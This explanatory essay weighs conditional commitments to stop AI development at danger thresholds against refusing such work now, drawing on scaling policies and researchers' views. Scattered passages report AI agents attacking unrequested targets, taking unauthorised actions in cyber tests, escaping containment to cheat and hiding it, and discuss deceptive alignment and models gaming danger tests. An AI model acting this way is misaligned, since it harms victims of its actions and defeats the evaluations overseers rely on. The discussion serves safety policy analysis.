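# Promising to stop AI development at a later danger threshold, and whether the promise postpones refusal

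## What it means to promise to stop later

Some people who believe that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe help build it anyway, on the understanding that the work will stop or slow once AI systems reach a defined level of danger. Since 2023, AI companies have published policies based on the same reasoning. A *stopping point* is the condition under which a person or company says it would stop the work. *Deferral* is continuing the work now while setting the stopping point at a later condition.

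People who defer stopping do not necessarily think the technology is safe. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, who had researched training methods at OpenAI and then at Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on aligning AI systems with human goals and values, publicly agreed with Coxon about the danger. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10 percent. He also said that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. But he rates the risk from existing models as low, according to *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (Maxwell, 2026). He fears later systems and recursive self-improvement, in which AI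 systems build more capable successors, which then do the same. In an earlier essay, *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, he called most current language models "pretty well aligned" and said he was "very worried" about the future.

Joe Carlsmith is another example. He spent about seven years at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, where he wrote reports on power-seeking and scheming AI, and then took a job at Anthropic helping to design the character of its model Claude. He announced the move in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025). The estimate is not unusual either. Nolan cites a 2022 survey in which the typical machine learning researcher gave a 5 percent chance of AI causing extinction or something similarly severe, and 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced systems.

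Deferral gives people who believe this a reason to keep working. The argument is that today's model is not the dangerous one, and that the work will stop before the dangerous one arrives. This holds up only if somebody notices in time that the dangerous model is close, and then stops. Other reasons for continuing don't require a stopping point. Samuel Marks, who leads another Anthropic team and was speaking for himself, said that companies keep building because of commercial pressure and fear of "less responsible" competitors.

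### How an if-then commitment works

Developers put deferral in writing as an *if-then commitment*, which says that if a model can do X, the developer will have safeguard Y in place or will hold back. Holden Karnofsky, who credits the term to another paper, explained the idea in detail in a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. To make such a commitment, the developer names a threat, describes the AI ability that would make the threat real, tests models for that ability, and says in advance which safeguards or what kind of halt will follow. The described level of ability is a *capability threshold*, which Karnofsky calls a "tripwire". His worked example is chemical and biological weapons.

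A person with the right training could make some of these weapons on a modest budget and without especially scarce materials, but few people have that training, and fewer still would want to use it this way. An AI model that could replace an expert adviser would remove this shortage of expertise for anyone with access to the model. How much this would increase the threat also depends on things outside AI, such as how tightly suppliers control DNA synthesis.

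Karnofsky then defines the threshold as the ability to advise a malicious person interactively, to the point where that person has a substantial chance (perhaps more than 10 percent) of producing and releasing a catastrophically damaging weapon. The imagined attacker has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep expertise in the field. Karnofsky leaves open how much damage counts as catastrophic, and the commitment's benefits and drawbacks depend heavily on that choice.

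Testing is harder, because nobody can run the ideal experiment, which would give novices a laboratory and the model, tell them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a control group. Researchers can instead have volunteers do similar laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, or have a human expert play the future model over chat and see where the advice helps most. Both are slow and expensive. Most tests in use when Karnofsky wrote were much simpler, such as questions about biology and chemistry. A model that fails a task much easier than giving weapons advice probably cannot give that advice, but passing does not show that it can. Developers therefore need a buffer, so that the "then" part begins when tests show the threshold is near. A test can also miss an ability because the testers did not prompt or fine-tune the model well enough, or overstate it because the model memorised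 similar questions in training.

If the model does have the ability, the developer must meet two requirements. It may release the model only in a form that determined users reliably fail to extract the dangerous advice from, because users can "jailbreak" a model by finding patterns of dialogue that get around its training to refuse. It must also store the model so securely that a terrorist group would be highly unlikely to obtain its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because someone who has the weights can remove that training. A developer that cannot meet these requirements should not release the model or even store it, which in practice probably means pausing further development as the warning signs appear.

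Karnofsky acknowledged that it will probably never be possible to rule out that a given model has crossed a threshold, and that people who think the risks are huge and imminent are unlikely to find any such scheme cautious enough. That concession is awkward because deferral is supposed to satisfy the consciences of those same people.

### Where the idea came from

The first company policy of this kind came about a year before Karnofsky's primer. On 19 September 2023, Anthropic (2023) issued version 1.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*. It credited the researcher Paul Christiano and ARC Evals, a group now called METR that tests models for dangerous abilities. A *responsible scaling policy*, or RSP, is a company's published policy linking capability thresholds to safeguards. The industry's general term for such documents is "safety framework".

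Anthropic built its policy around AI Safety Levels (ASLs), sets of safeguards loosely modelled on the biosafety levels used in laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens. ASL-1 covered systems with no meaningful catastrophic risk, such as a chess program. ASL-2 covered the models that existed at the time, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but were too unreliable for it to be useful. ASL-3 covered models that substantially raised the risk of catastrophic misuse or showed low-level autonomy. Anthropic left ASL-4 undefined and promised to define it before training any ASL-3 model, an approach it compared to "building the airplane while flying it".

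Anthropic planned to test its models after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, which is roughly the computing power a model would have needed if training techniques had not improved. It planned to set its warning thresholds about sixfold below the dangerous level, so a model just under a threshold at one test would still be below the dangerous level by a factor of about 1.5 at the next. This margin assumes that Anthropic could locate the dangerous level accurately, and it conceded that nobody could yet put a true upper bound on what a model can do.

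If an alarm went off before the next level's security measures were ready, Anthropic would pause training and investigate. If the alarm proved too cautious, staff would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put its security measures in place. If the model had already passed it, Anthropic would lock down the weights and senior staff would consider deleting them. Anthropic itself judged whether an alarm was too cautious, though its board had to approve changes to the policy.

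A week after Anthropic's policy, ARC Evals published the general proposal, METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)*. A good policy, on this account, covers five things:

- limits: which observed abilities would make further scaling unsafe
- protections: which safeguards the developer needs to contain the risk
- evaluation: how it will catch early warning signs
- response: whether it is prepared to pause if protections lag behind
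- accountability: how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

METR expected a promise to stop at a danger threshold to appeal both to people who wanted a moratorium and to people who thought it too early to worry, since each group could expect the tests to show it was right. METR also wrote that if AI could cause human extinction, or could automate AI research and so bring that danger sooner, sufficient protections might require advances in basic science, and a policy might commit the developer to pause indefinitely.

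The proposal also had an escape clause. In some scenarios, a developer might continue scaling if it judged its rivals' scaling unacceptably dangerous and had exhausted other remedies. It would then have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that its own scaling was no longer safe. Anthropic's version was narrower and allowed it to loosen its commitments in an "extreme emergency", such as reckless scaling by a rogue state. Anthropic also measured danger against search engines and textbooks, so a rival's dangerous model did not make its own acceptable. The alternative is to count only *marginal risk*, the risk a developer adds to the risk that other developers' systems already create.

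Soon after the proposal appeared, some people suspected that a later stop might displace an earlier one. In October 2023, METR edited its page because readers worried that it seemed to present conditional pauses as a good substitute for an immediate, reliable global pause, if one were achievable. METR added that its staff held varying views on the matter.

At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks and, "in the extreme", not to develop or deploy a model whose risks they could not keep below their thresholds. METR (2025) counted twelve published policies, including those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that twelve companies had published or updated frameworks during 2025. It called if-then commitments a key part of these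 frameworks, and found little outside checking of whether companies comply and no standardised audits.

### Halting training, halting release and adding safeguards

A *pause* is a temporary halt, and the word means little until readers know what will halt. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, Anthropic described the most notable part of its 2023 policy as its commitment to "pause the scaling" and/or "delay the deployment of new models", which are two quite different acts. Anthropic removed its pause commitment when it rewrote the policy in 2026.

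In its bioweapons example, METR distinguishes withholding a model from stopping development. If a developer cannot stop users from getting weapons advice, it should withhold the model from everyone, including its own staff, but it may continue training. If it cannot protect the model's weights from theft, withholding the model does not solve the problem, because a thief can steal the weights without a public release. The developer should then secure the weights as well as it can and stop developing further models with such abilities until its security improves.

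Adding safeguards while continuing halts nothing, except perhaps for as long as the safeguards take to build. It is still a legitimate way to keep an if-then commitment, and the one companies would much rather use. Several developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons. The frameworks that Bengio and colleagues compared differ widely in which response they attach to the upper levels of danger:

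| Company | Level reached | Promised response |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | High | Safeguards and security controls |
| OpenAI | Critical | Halt to further development until safeguards meet the required standard |
| Meta | High | No release |
| Meta | Critical | Halt to development |
| Naver | High risk | No deployment |
| Amazon | Critical capability threshold | No public release without appropriate safeguards |
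| Microsoft | High or critical | Further review and safeguards |
| Nvidia | Highest risk score | Detailed risk assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Of these six companies, only OpenAI and Meta tie a halt in development to a level of danger. Nvidia's highest score leads to an assessment and a committee.

Even "paused training" is unclear unless it specifies which training. In 2026, after models undergoing cyber tests took unauthorised actions in the real world, OpenAI and Anthropic both took steps to pause training while they investigated. Nolan wrote that both were also reportedly working on more powerful models, and OpenAI told reporters that on 28 August it had begun training one significantly stronger than any it had released.

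### Refusal, stigma and taboo

*Refusal* means declining to do the work at all, whether by not joining a company, resigning or turning down a task. Coxon's resignation was a refusal. One person can refuse without anyone else's agreement, but the work may continue with a replacement.

*Stigma* is social disapproval of people for doing a certain kind of work. It depends on other people, such as colleagues who think less of someone for taking the job or friends who ask how they can defend it. A *taboo* is a shared prohibition so settled that people hardly consider breaking it, whatever the expected gain. Some other sciences have limits that are closer to taboos than to if-then commitments.

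A conditional promise to stop is hard to reconcile with a taboo, because nobody drafts conditions for doing what a taboo forbids, and drafting such conditions is most of the work in a safety framework. Anthropic acknowledged this in 2023, writing that its goal was "not to prohibit development" of more dangerous models but to make their use safe. A researcher who joins a company with such a policy can accurately say that the company has promised to stop if things get bad. That may be a good reason to join, but it may also keep colleagues from disapproving and keep the researcher from asking whether things are already bad enough.

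A conditional promise could prepare people to stop by serving as a *commitment device*, an arrangement made in advance that makes a plan difficult or impossible to abandon later. It could also excuse them from stopping by postponing every objection. The policy Anthropic published in September 2023 and the announcement of it support both readings. The company undertook to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause in model training, which is preparation for stopping. The announcement also assured customers that their current use of Claude would not change, which fits the second reading.

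## The case for working now and stopping at a later threshold

Defenders of deferral have mostly argued for it in pieces, in blog posts and forum threads, and they do not all defend the same pieces. Put together, the argument has four premises:

1. Current models carry little catastrophic risk.
2. Stopping now would cost more than it would gain.
3. Developers can detect danger before it arrives.
4. Once they detect it, they will be able and willing to stop.

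Anyone who accepts all four claims has good reason to keep working, even if the later systems look frightening. Yet some of the most careful defenders doubt at least one of the claims and still keep working or support conditional policies.

### How dangerous today's models are

Evan Hubinger holds almost exactly this view. His low estimate of the risk from present models is consistent with his 10 percent estimate of the chance of extinction if nearly all the danger comes from systems that nobody has built yet. But in September 2026 he also wrote that the self-improvement he fears "is happening faster than we thought", according to *More than 10% chance AI could kill all humans*, a news report by the British radio station Gaydio.

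Paul Christiano, whom Anthropic credited in its 2023 policy, joined OpenAI's board and safety committee the same week. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) quotes his warning, also conditional, that building superintelligence without more robust alignment would mean permanently losing control of it, and that most people could then die.

A judgement that risk is low can quickly go out of date. In July 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's agents carried out cyberattacks on targets that nobody had asked them to attack, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that the economic damage was minimal, but in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) he worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the entire internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers. If he is right, incidents could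 go from harmless to catastrophic within months, and a test that developers run once or twice a year could miss the change.

The premise also leaves out two risks. The research behind a harmless model may bring a dangerous one closer, and a model that is harmless today may become dangerous later. Holden Karnofsky argued in 2023 that if thieves took a model's weights and spread them, later improvements in fine-tuning or tools could make that same model more dangerous. He concluded that even training models slightly bigger than the best of the time added "nontrivially" to the risks.

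### What an early stop would cost and gain

That warning comes from Karnofsky's *We're Not Ready* (2023), which is nonetheless one of the main defences of conditional policies. It opens by disclosing that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through his spouse. He put the risk of misaligned AI running the world at 10 to 90 percent if developers built sufficiently advanced AI soon and on the current path. He thought adequate protection would require both years of work on information security and alignment breakthroughs that nobody could schedule.

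He wrote that if everyone shared his views, the world would pause now. Regulation would stop work worldwide on making general AI more capable, along with building the most useful hardware for large training runs and researching algorithms for the same purpose. The pause would lift once it was clear how to go somewhat further with negligible risk of catastrophe, and would resume before anyone went beyond that. He thought this cycle of pauses and small steps might reasonably last decades.

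Karnofsky did not campaign for this because a campaign might produce a partial pause instead. Some countries might pause while researchers moved to others. A ban might cover large training runs but leave chips and algorithms free to improve, so that progress after the ban would be far faster than without it. Loosely enforced rules might bind only the developers who cared about the danger. He was unsure how bad these outcomes would be. He guessed that a US law capping training runs at about the scale of the best existing models would probably be good, even with weak enforcement, because it would show other countries how seriously the United States took the threat. He thought it would be bad to rely on executive orders that the next administration was likely to overturn.

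He saw conditional policies as a "robustly good compromise". Like METR, he expected them to attract people who disagreed about the danger, including those who cared most about staying ahead of other countries. The parties could agree that some conditions would justify a pause without ruling out others, and could revise the list of conditions later. He also wrote that such policies were not enough, and that regulation would be necessary and should almost certainly be stricter than anything companies imposed on themselves.

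This argument is about building a coalition and doesn't depend on current models being safe. It works only if the conditions get tighter as people learn more, but they can also get looser. In 2026 Karnofsky himself defended Anthropic's rewritten policy, which had dropped the pause commitment.

Amodei objects to stopping early for a different reason. In September 2026 he wrote that a pause "made little sense" in 2023 because there would have been nothing useful to do with the time. Models then could not act coherently as agents or engage in significant deception or cheating, so he thought studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He calls current models "an almost endless gold mine of insight" and argues that an extra year or two before models reach critical capability could greatly reduce the risk if developers spent it on alignment.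 By then he was arguing for a slower pace, but not for a halt to training.

If he is right, a month of pause does more good late than early, and the best time for it is shortly before the danger. I wouldn't call this the best argument for deferral in this literature, because there is awkward evidence against it.

In October 2023, Karnofsky thought that researchers could "already learn a huge amount" about alignment by studying the models of the time, the same ones Amodei compares to bacteria. He also listed work that didn't require a more capable model to study, above all securing weights against theft. Amodei's argument covers alignment research but not this other work. It is also easier to make in hindsight. By his own account, Amodei changed his mind only after AI had begun to speed up the building of its successors, which is late for someone who plans to slow down just before the danger.

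Stopping would also forgo the good that AI would have done in the meantime. Carlsmith roughly estimates this loss in *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*. About 0.75 percent of people die each year, and he assumes a further 0.1 percent yearly chance of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI. Even if safe superintelligence would remove both risks completely, a year of delay would be worth it if it cut the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. Carlsmith thinks a reduction of that size would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades.

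He contrasts this with a 2026 analysis by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who counted only the interests of people now alive. Bostrom favoured a slowdown of a few years at most, starting once developers have the most advanced systems they can make safe, which supports deferral. Both calculations assume a pause that everyone obeys and that ends at the right moment, which Carlsmith admits is far from reality. Still, if his numbers are roughly right, the lost benefits of AI are not enough to rule out a pause of a few years. The case against stopping now then has to rest on the harm of stopping badly or alone, or on the claim that researchers would learn almost nothing in the first years of a pause.

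### Whether tests can catch the danger in time

Hubinger's *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023) gives the fullest account of how detection should work. He disclosed that he worked at Anthropic and had helped draft its policy. He calls the central idea "evaluation-gated scaling".

The argument depends on the kind of evaluation. A *capabilities evaluation* measures whether a model could do something if it tried, such as copying itself without human help. A *safety evaluation* measures whether it would ever try, for instance, to talk people out of shutting it down. Hubinger thought developers could already run capabilities evaluations reliably with fine-tuning and careful engineering. Nobody knew what safety evaluation would be good enough for a model capable of taking over.

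His plan works around that gap. While models are weak, developers rely almost entirely on capabilities evaluations, because a model that is incapable of a takeover need not be trustworthy. The policies openly leave the safety evaluation for stronger models unspecified, and governments turn the policies into law. Meanwhile, researchers learn to read a model's internal workings well enough to rule out *deceptive alignment*, in which a model behaves well in training while pursuing other aims. This inspection then serves as the missing safety evaluation. A developer whose model might be capable of a takeover must stop scaling until the model passes, which pushes money into the research needed to pass.

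Hubinger offered this as one way things could go well and said he did not expect it to happen by default. He also thought it hardly mattered which dangerous ability the tests measured, since most such abilities should increase together. Developers can check whether they do, and he proposed changing the plan if they did not.

The tests have produced clear results at least some of the time. Hubinger wrote in a forum comment that Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 before release against its next thresholds for weapons and for AI research, and found it below both. Self-improving AI is a harder case because Anthropic's 2023 safety margin was a multiple of effective compute, and if AI speeds up AI research, developers get through the same margin in less time. Hubinger's remark that this is happening faster than expected is some evidence that well-informed people misjudge when AI will reach a threshold.

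### Whether a developer would stop

Hubinger said companies would sign up because the strictest conditions apply only to future models, and companies and governments are "more willing to sacrifice potential future value than realized present value". This explains well why promises to stop later are easy to get. It is also a reason to doubt them, because by the time a model reaches the threshold, it has paying customers and stopping would mean sacrificing present value.

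He answered that law would have replaced goodwill by then. He thought voluntary promises should come first because governments are good at dealing with an industry in which 80 percent of companies have committed to safety standards and the rest are charging ahead. In a reply beneath the post, one reader defended the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which had called for a six-month pause in training the largest models. The reader argued that the competitive pressure that drives scaling also discourages a company from pausing "until" it believes things are safe, and pushes it to end any pause quickly. The reader wanted outside bodies to decide when scaling could resume.

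There is some evidence that a company will hold back a model even when it has commercial reasons to release it. In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Claude Mythos Preview from general release. In *Dario's weird race to the top*, the computer scientist David Bau (2026) pointed out that it did so while revenue from coding agents was growing and competition with OpenAI was fierce. He took this as a sign that idealism was winning, "at least so far", and expected Wall Street and the national security establishment to press for a quick end to the pause. Stopping training is harder than withholding a release, because the developer gives up its place among its rivals as well as some sales.

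A plan to stop later also depends, more than any other plan does, on being able to stop. Carlsmith calls preparing for this "building the brakes", meaning giving society the option to restrain AI if stronger evidence shows that safety requires it. Amodei, whose company Anthropic has the best-known plan of this kind, wrote in June 2026 that many safety advocates, including Anthropic, had concentrated on measures that "preserve optionality", such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. He thought these measures were not enough.

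Carlsmith's decision to join Anthropic shows that a person can work there without relying much on the company stopping. In the post announcing it, Carlsmith gave a double-digit probability that the technology would destroy humanity's entire future, and wrote that neither Anthropic nor anyone else had an adequate plan for building superintelligence. He thought the medical and economic benefits did not justify the risk, and that the only viable justification for trying was that somebody else might do it anyway. He took the job because he thought helping to design Claude's character might be the most useful thing he could do.

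Carlsmith loosely described a stopping point. He wrote that a time might come when Anthropic should "unilaterally drop out of the race" and turn to advocacy, or to safety research that it gives away. He attached no capability threshold, test or date to this, and a reader asked what the conditions would be. Carlsmith wished he were more confident that Anthropic would drop out when the time came, and in a footnote he was wary of relying on the company to act well at "crippling" commercial cost. He said he would leave Anthropic if he concluded that working there was a mistake, and would treat losing the ability to write publicly as a strong reason to go. He guessed that he was most likely to leave because he could do better work elsewhere.

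### Putting numbers on the argument

A small calculation shows how much depends on detection and on the will to stop. Suppose that a developer's work carries a 0.5 percent risk of catastrophe before the dangerous threshold and a further 10 percent if it carries on past it. Let *d* be the chance that the developer detects the crossing in time, and *w* the chance that it then stops. It avoids the later risk only if it does both, which has probability *d* × *w*. So:

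total risk ≈ 0.5% + (1 − *d* × *w*) × 10%

The inputs are made up. Even the 10 percent figures that researchers give in public are loose, and Axios notes that inside a lab such a number can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty. The pattern matters more than the values:

| | *w* = 0.5 | *w* = 0.7 | *w* = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *d* = 0.5 | 8.0% | 7.0% | 6.0% |
| *d* = 0.7 | 7.0% | 5.6% | 4.2% |
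| *d* = 0.9 | 6.0% | 4.2% | 2.4% |

A developer that never stops runs a risk of 10.5 percent. Deferral removes more than three quarters of that risk when *d* and *w* are both 0.9, but less than a quarter when both are 0.5, even though "we'll probably notice, and we'll probably stop" would then be only slightly too optimistic. Because the two chances multiply, a high value for one cannot make up for a low value for the other. With perfect tests and a *w* of 0.5, the total risk is still 5.5 percent. Reducing it to 1 percent would require *d* and *w* to both be about 0.97.

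The low risk of current models, which defenders of deferral mention most often, contributes only the 0.5 percent. Cutting that figure to zero would barely change the result.

The formula understates the risk of deferral because it treats a stop as permanent. Karnofsky and Hubinger both describe pauses that end once protections are good enough, and some risk would remain after that. If resuming with better protections carries a 2 percent risk, the total with *d* and *w* at 0.9 rises from 2.4 to about 4 percent. The formula also leaves out other developers, who may cross the threshold whatever this one does. That possibility makes both stopping later and refusing now less effective.

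An employee can make a similar calculation about resigning, where *d* is the chance of recognising from inside the company that it has gone too far, and *w* is the chance of leaving after recognising it. To estimate *d*, the employee needs some idea of what "too far" would look like, which is what Carlsmith's reader was asking for.

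## The case for refusing now

People who want AI development to stop today mostly agree with Hubinger and Karnofsky about how badly it could end. Some of their arguments are for a halt by companies and governments, and others are for individual researchers to resign or never join. Someone can accept one kind and reject the other, for example by supporting a worldwide halt but thinking that one engineer's resignation would achieve nothing.

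### Who has to prove what

A conditional policy lets work continue until tests show danger, whereas critics want work to halt until the developer shows that it is safe. The two rules lead to the same decision when the evidence is clear, but to opposite decisions when nobody knows how dangerous a model is, which is common with new models.

Simeon Campos (2023), in *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong*, argued for halting by default. He was helping to write standards for AI and had spent several months studying safety standards in dangerous industries, mainly nuclear power. Operators in those industries first state how likely and how severe a harm they will tolerate. They then list what could go wrong, estimate each risk, and change the design until the risks fall below that limit. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires reactor designs to meet a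 theoretical limit of one case of core damage in 10,000 years. An operator who answers "we don't know" fails, because operators must show that the risk is low.

Anthropic's 2023 policy listed abilities to test for but didn't state how much risk the company would accept. It said an ASL-3 model was "unlikely" to be able to survive on its own in the real world. Campos pointed out that "unlikely" could mean one in ten or one in a thousand, and he doubted that Anthropic's staff could demonstrate the lower figure. METR's sample threshold for biological weapons had the same problem. It described a model that could bring most people with any life sciences degree up to the level of a specialist with a PhD. Campos asked whether it would be fine if the model did this for only 10 percent of them, a question nobody can answer without a stated limit on the risk.

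He also asked forecasters and safety researchers for the yearly chance that an ASL-3 system would cause human extinction. Several answers were above 1 percent, and the highest was 5 percent. This was an informal poll of acquaintances, so the figures are weak evidence. The lack of a catastrophe since then doesn't refute them, because even at 5 percent a year, 19 years in 20 would pass without one.

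Others have asked for something similar. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, which compared Anthropic's policy with British government guidance, recommended that companies define risk thresholds outsiders can verify. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* that David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned in the autumn of 2026 and wrote that AI labs should run like nuclear plants.

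Campos objected most strongly to METR's escape clause for a developer that fears its rivals. He called it the "white knight clause" and said it made the commitments useless, because no company thinks of itself as the bad one. The developer would have to explain itself to the state, but a state so inattentive that it needs a company to step in would hardly deter that company.

A commenter who supported the policies found the post frustrating. The commenter wrote that everyone already agreed the existing policies were insufficient, and that what mattered was whether putting them into law now would make stricter law easier later. The commenter expected AI's growing economic importance to keep creating chances to legislate. Campos had asked for evidence that any industry had tightened this kind of promise within five years. The example he could think of was aviation, which took decades and many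 crashes. In a separate exchange, Karnofsky answered that individual companies often revise their policies much faster than industries revise their standards.

Karnofsky was right about the speed, but Anthropic removed its pause pledge, which counts against his argument. The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026) also notes the removal. This is only one pledge at one company, but postponing refusal depends on it more than on any other pledge.

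A more basic difficulty with halting by default is that a developer held to the nuclear standard could not pass. Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will fail because they understand reactors, but nobody understands a large language model nearly as well. The rule would therefore amount to a ban of unknown length. This would not trouble Campos, who thinks poor understanding is a reason to hold back, or Karnofsky, who would have preferred a pause. Both would put the burden of proof on developers if they could, but they disagree about whether asking for less in the meantime brings that closer.

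Companies have already accepted part of the burden of proof. In 2025, several of them added bioweapons safeguards without waiting for proof of danger, but they have not applied the same rule to training.

### Present work as an input to later systems

Developing a safe model can still be unsafe because the work contributes to later models. Its training methods carry over to its successors, its revenue pays for them, and the model may help develop them. In a 2023 forum exchange, a pause advocate accepted that the models of the time were not dangerous, but thought they might become dangerous if developers used them for long enough to improve AI.

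Yoshua Bengio makes the argument from experience. His deep learning research helped make today's AI systems possible, and he now regrets how long he ignored the warnings. In *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (Bengio, 2026), an open letter, he writes that he used to treat catastrophic risk as remote and as something other people would fix in time. He calls this motivated reasoning that let him keep doing work he loved. He changed course after ChatGPT appeared, and wonders whether the world would be better off if he and his colleagues had listened earlier. None of his early systems could have hurt many people, so a promise to stop at a later danger threshold would have allowed all of that work.

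A hypothetical case shows the problem with stopping later. An engineer finds a way to train models with 5 percent less computing power. The engineer's company uses the method in its next model, colleagues build on it, and rivals learn of it when staff change jobs. Two years later, a model crosses a capability threshold and the engineer resigns as promised. The company loses the engineer's future work but can still use the method.

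A researcher who wants to avoid contributing to a dangerous system needs to stop before making the discovery, while the models still look harmless, because others can keep using the results after the researcher leaves. Coxon could not take back his work on training methods by resigning. A later stopping point works well for some jobs, such as operating a reactor, where the plant needs somebody at the controls every day and an operator who walks out stops contributing entirely.

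The same holds for a company. In the calculation above, a developer with perfect tests that was certain to stop ran a total risk of 0.5 percent. If its earlier research had also raised the chance of a catastrophe at another company by 2 percentage points, its total contribution would be about 2.5 percent. Even stopping promptly at the threshold would not reduce the extra 2 points.

The best reply is that the extra 2 points are probably far too high. Thousands of people work on these problems, and if one engineer doesn't find the saving, another may find it within weeks. An individual is responsible only for the difference, which may be a few days of progress. This reply is good for most individuals, but less good for a leading company, whose products show competitors what is possible, or for a researcher with rare ideas. It also weakens a common reason for staying, because a safety researcher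 who is easy to replace does little good by staying.

Defenders of deferral can add that research on present models improves safety as well as capability, which is why Amodei wanted these models to study. Bengio partly agrees, since he founded a non-profit, LawZero, to build AI systems that are "safe-by-design". Fortune (2026) reports that he worries even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons", and that he hopes LawZero's board will guard against this. He thinks some AI research should continue because it reduces the danger, but that the large companies are mostly doing research that does not. That claim is harder to establish than the fact that research accumulates.

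### The promise as political cover

Connor Leahy and Gabe Alfour, of the AI company Conjecture, argued in a 2023 forum post that conditional policies were making a halt harder to achieve. They had met many people in AI safety who privately thought that all progress towards human-level AI should stop. These people considered a stop infeasible, so they campaigned for policies that seemed more realistic and kept quiet about their own view to be taken seriously. Leahy and Alfour called this lying, whatever the intention.

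They said the promise did practical harm. When they asked for a halt, people told them that they were a minority and that most of the safety community saw an acceptable way to continue. By their account, Amodei had used Anthropic's policy to present a moratorium as the most extreme version of an extreme position, and companies used the policies against them in the same way. They accused Paul Christiano of staying silent while others used his idea to "safety-wash" scaling, or make it look safer than it was.

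Campos thought the name caused some of the harm, because "responsible scaling" implies, before anyone has run a test, that scaling will continue. He expected companies to lobby for weak versions, and policymakers to struggle to tell them from strict ones when the differences were in unquantified details. He proposed calling the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and printing a warning on each that it was unfit as public policy.

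Commenting as simeon c, he also challenged Karnofsky's phrase "robustly good compromise", writing that the policies were a compromise only with people more optimistic than Karnofsky. Karnofsky replied that he had meant that, because at the time a deal with people who wanted less caution was the most likely way to make progress. This is a sensible account of bargaining, but Karnofsky was also conceding that the people calling for a halt had no part in the deal, although outsiders might reasonably have assumed that it represented them.

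Promising to stop later would do less damage if the stop were certain to come. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubted in 2023 that it was. He wrote that such a plan needs a clear threshold that triggers something close to a full stop and that developers cannot game, and he did not see how the existing policies supplied one. His worry is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to become unreliable once people aim at it. A company that must pass a danger test has a strong incentive to train models that seem less dangerous, and may keep scaling them until they are too capable to control.

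One supporter of testing replied that models trained to predict text would find it very hard to hide an ability on purpose, and was 95 percent confident that this would not be a problem for that generation. A critic answered that tests can fail even if no model deceives the testers, because a model may behave well in every situation they think of and badly in one they cannot stage, such as having real power. Models have changed since that exchange. In September 2026, Bengio said that AI agents had escaped containment to cheat on their tasks and altered their answers to hide it (*Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council*). The 95 percent estimate now seems dated, although what he described is not the same as hiding an ability in a threshold test.

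The charge that these promises are dishonest is weaker than the charge that they provide cover for continuing development. One reader of Leahy and Alfour objected that a person who wants a $20 minimum wage can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide their preference for $20. Karnofsky had not hidden his preference for a pause. Another reader suspected that many of the people accused of lying did not hold the beliefs Leahy and Alfour attributed to them.

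In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation*, Christiano responded more directly to the charge that such policies provide cover for continued development. He thought that even preliminary policies such as Anthropic's made a pause more likely, because they created urgency about safeguards and specified when missing safeguards would matter. He also wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation.

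It is unclear from the record since 2023 which effect was larger. Some leaders were already playing down their fears before any such policy existed. A commenter on the Leahy and Alfour post recalled a Senate hearing in May 2023 at which a senator asked Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about his earlier statement that superhuman AI was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Altman talked about jobs and, when pressed, about "significant harm to the world".

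By the autumn of 2026, company leaders were speaking much more openly. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes the heads of frontier AI companies calling for a slowdown, and *Anthropic's call for binding AI rules marks a threshold* (Linford, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI told British lawmakers that voluntary pledges were not enough. So the promises did not silence company leaders permanently. But these appeals came after Anthropic had given up its pause pledge and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face, and either event could explain the change. Nobody can observe how soon the same leaders would have spoken without the policies.

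### Leaving now

Bengio addressed his October 2026 letter to "the researchers I trained and the ones who trained on my work". He asked them to consider honestly whether they wanted to take part in an effort that may be pushing humanity towards the brink, and told those who truly put safety first that it was time to leave.

Bengio argues that safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, and that it sometimes conflicts with their main goal of making the next model easier to ship. He says company leaders talk about the danger but have done too little about it. Each company says it must get there first because only it will use the technology morally, and American companies make the same argument for beating China. Bengio rejects both claims because he thinks no company, and neither country, is prepared to build AI safely. He doesn't expect enough regulation in time, even though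 the companies are asking for it. He also suggests LawZero as an alternative place to work. Canada and Germany had just committed more than $200 million to it, and he writes that it lacks time and people. He is therefore also recruiting, though that doesn't count against his argument.

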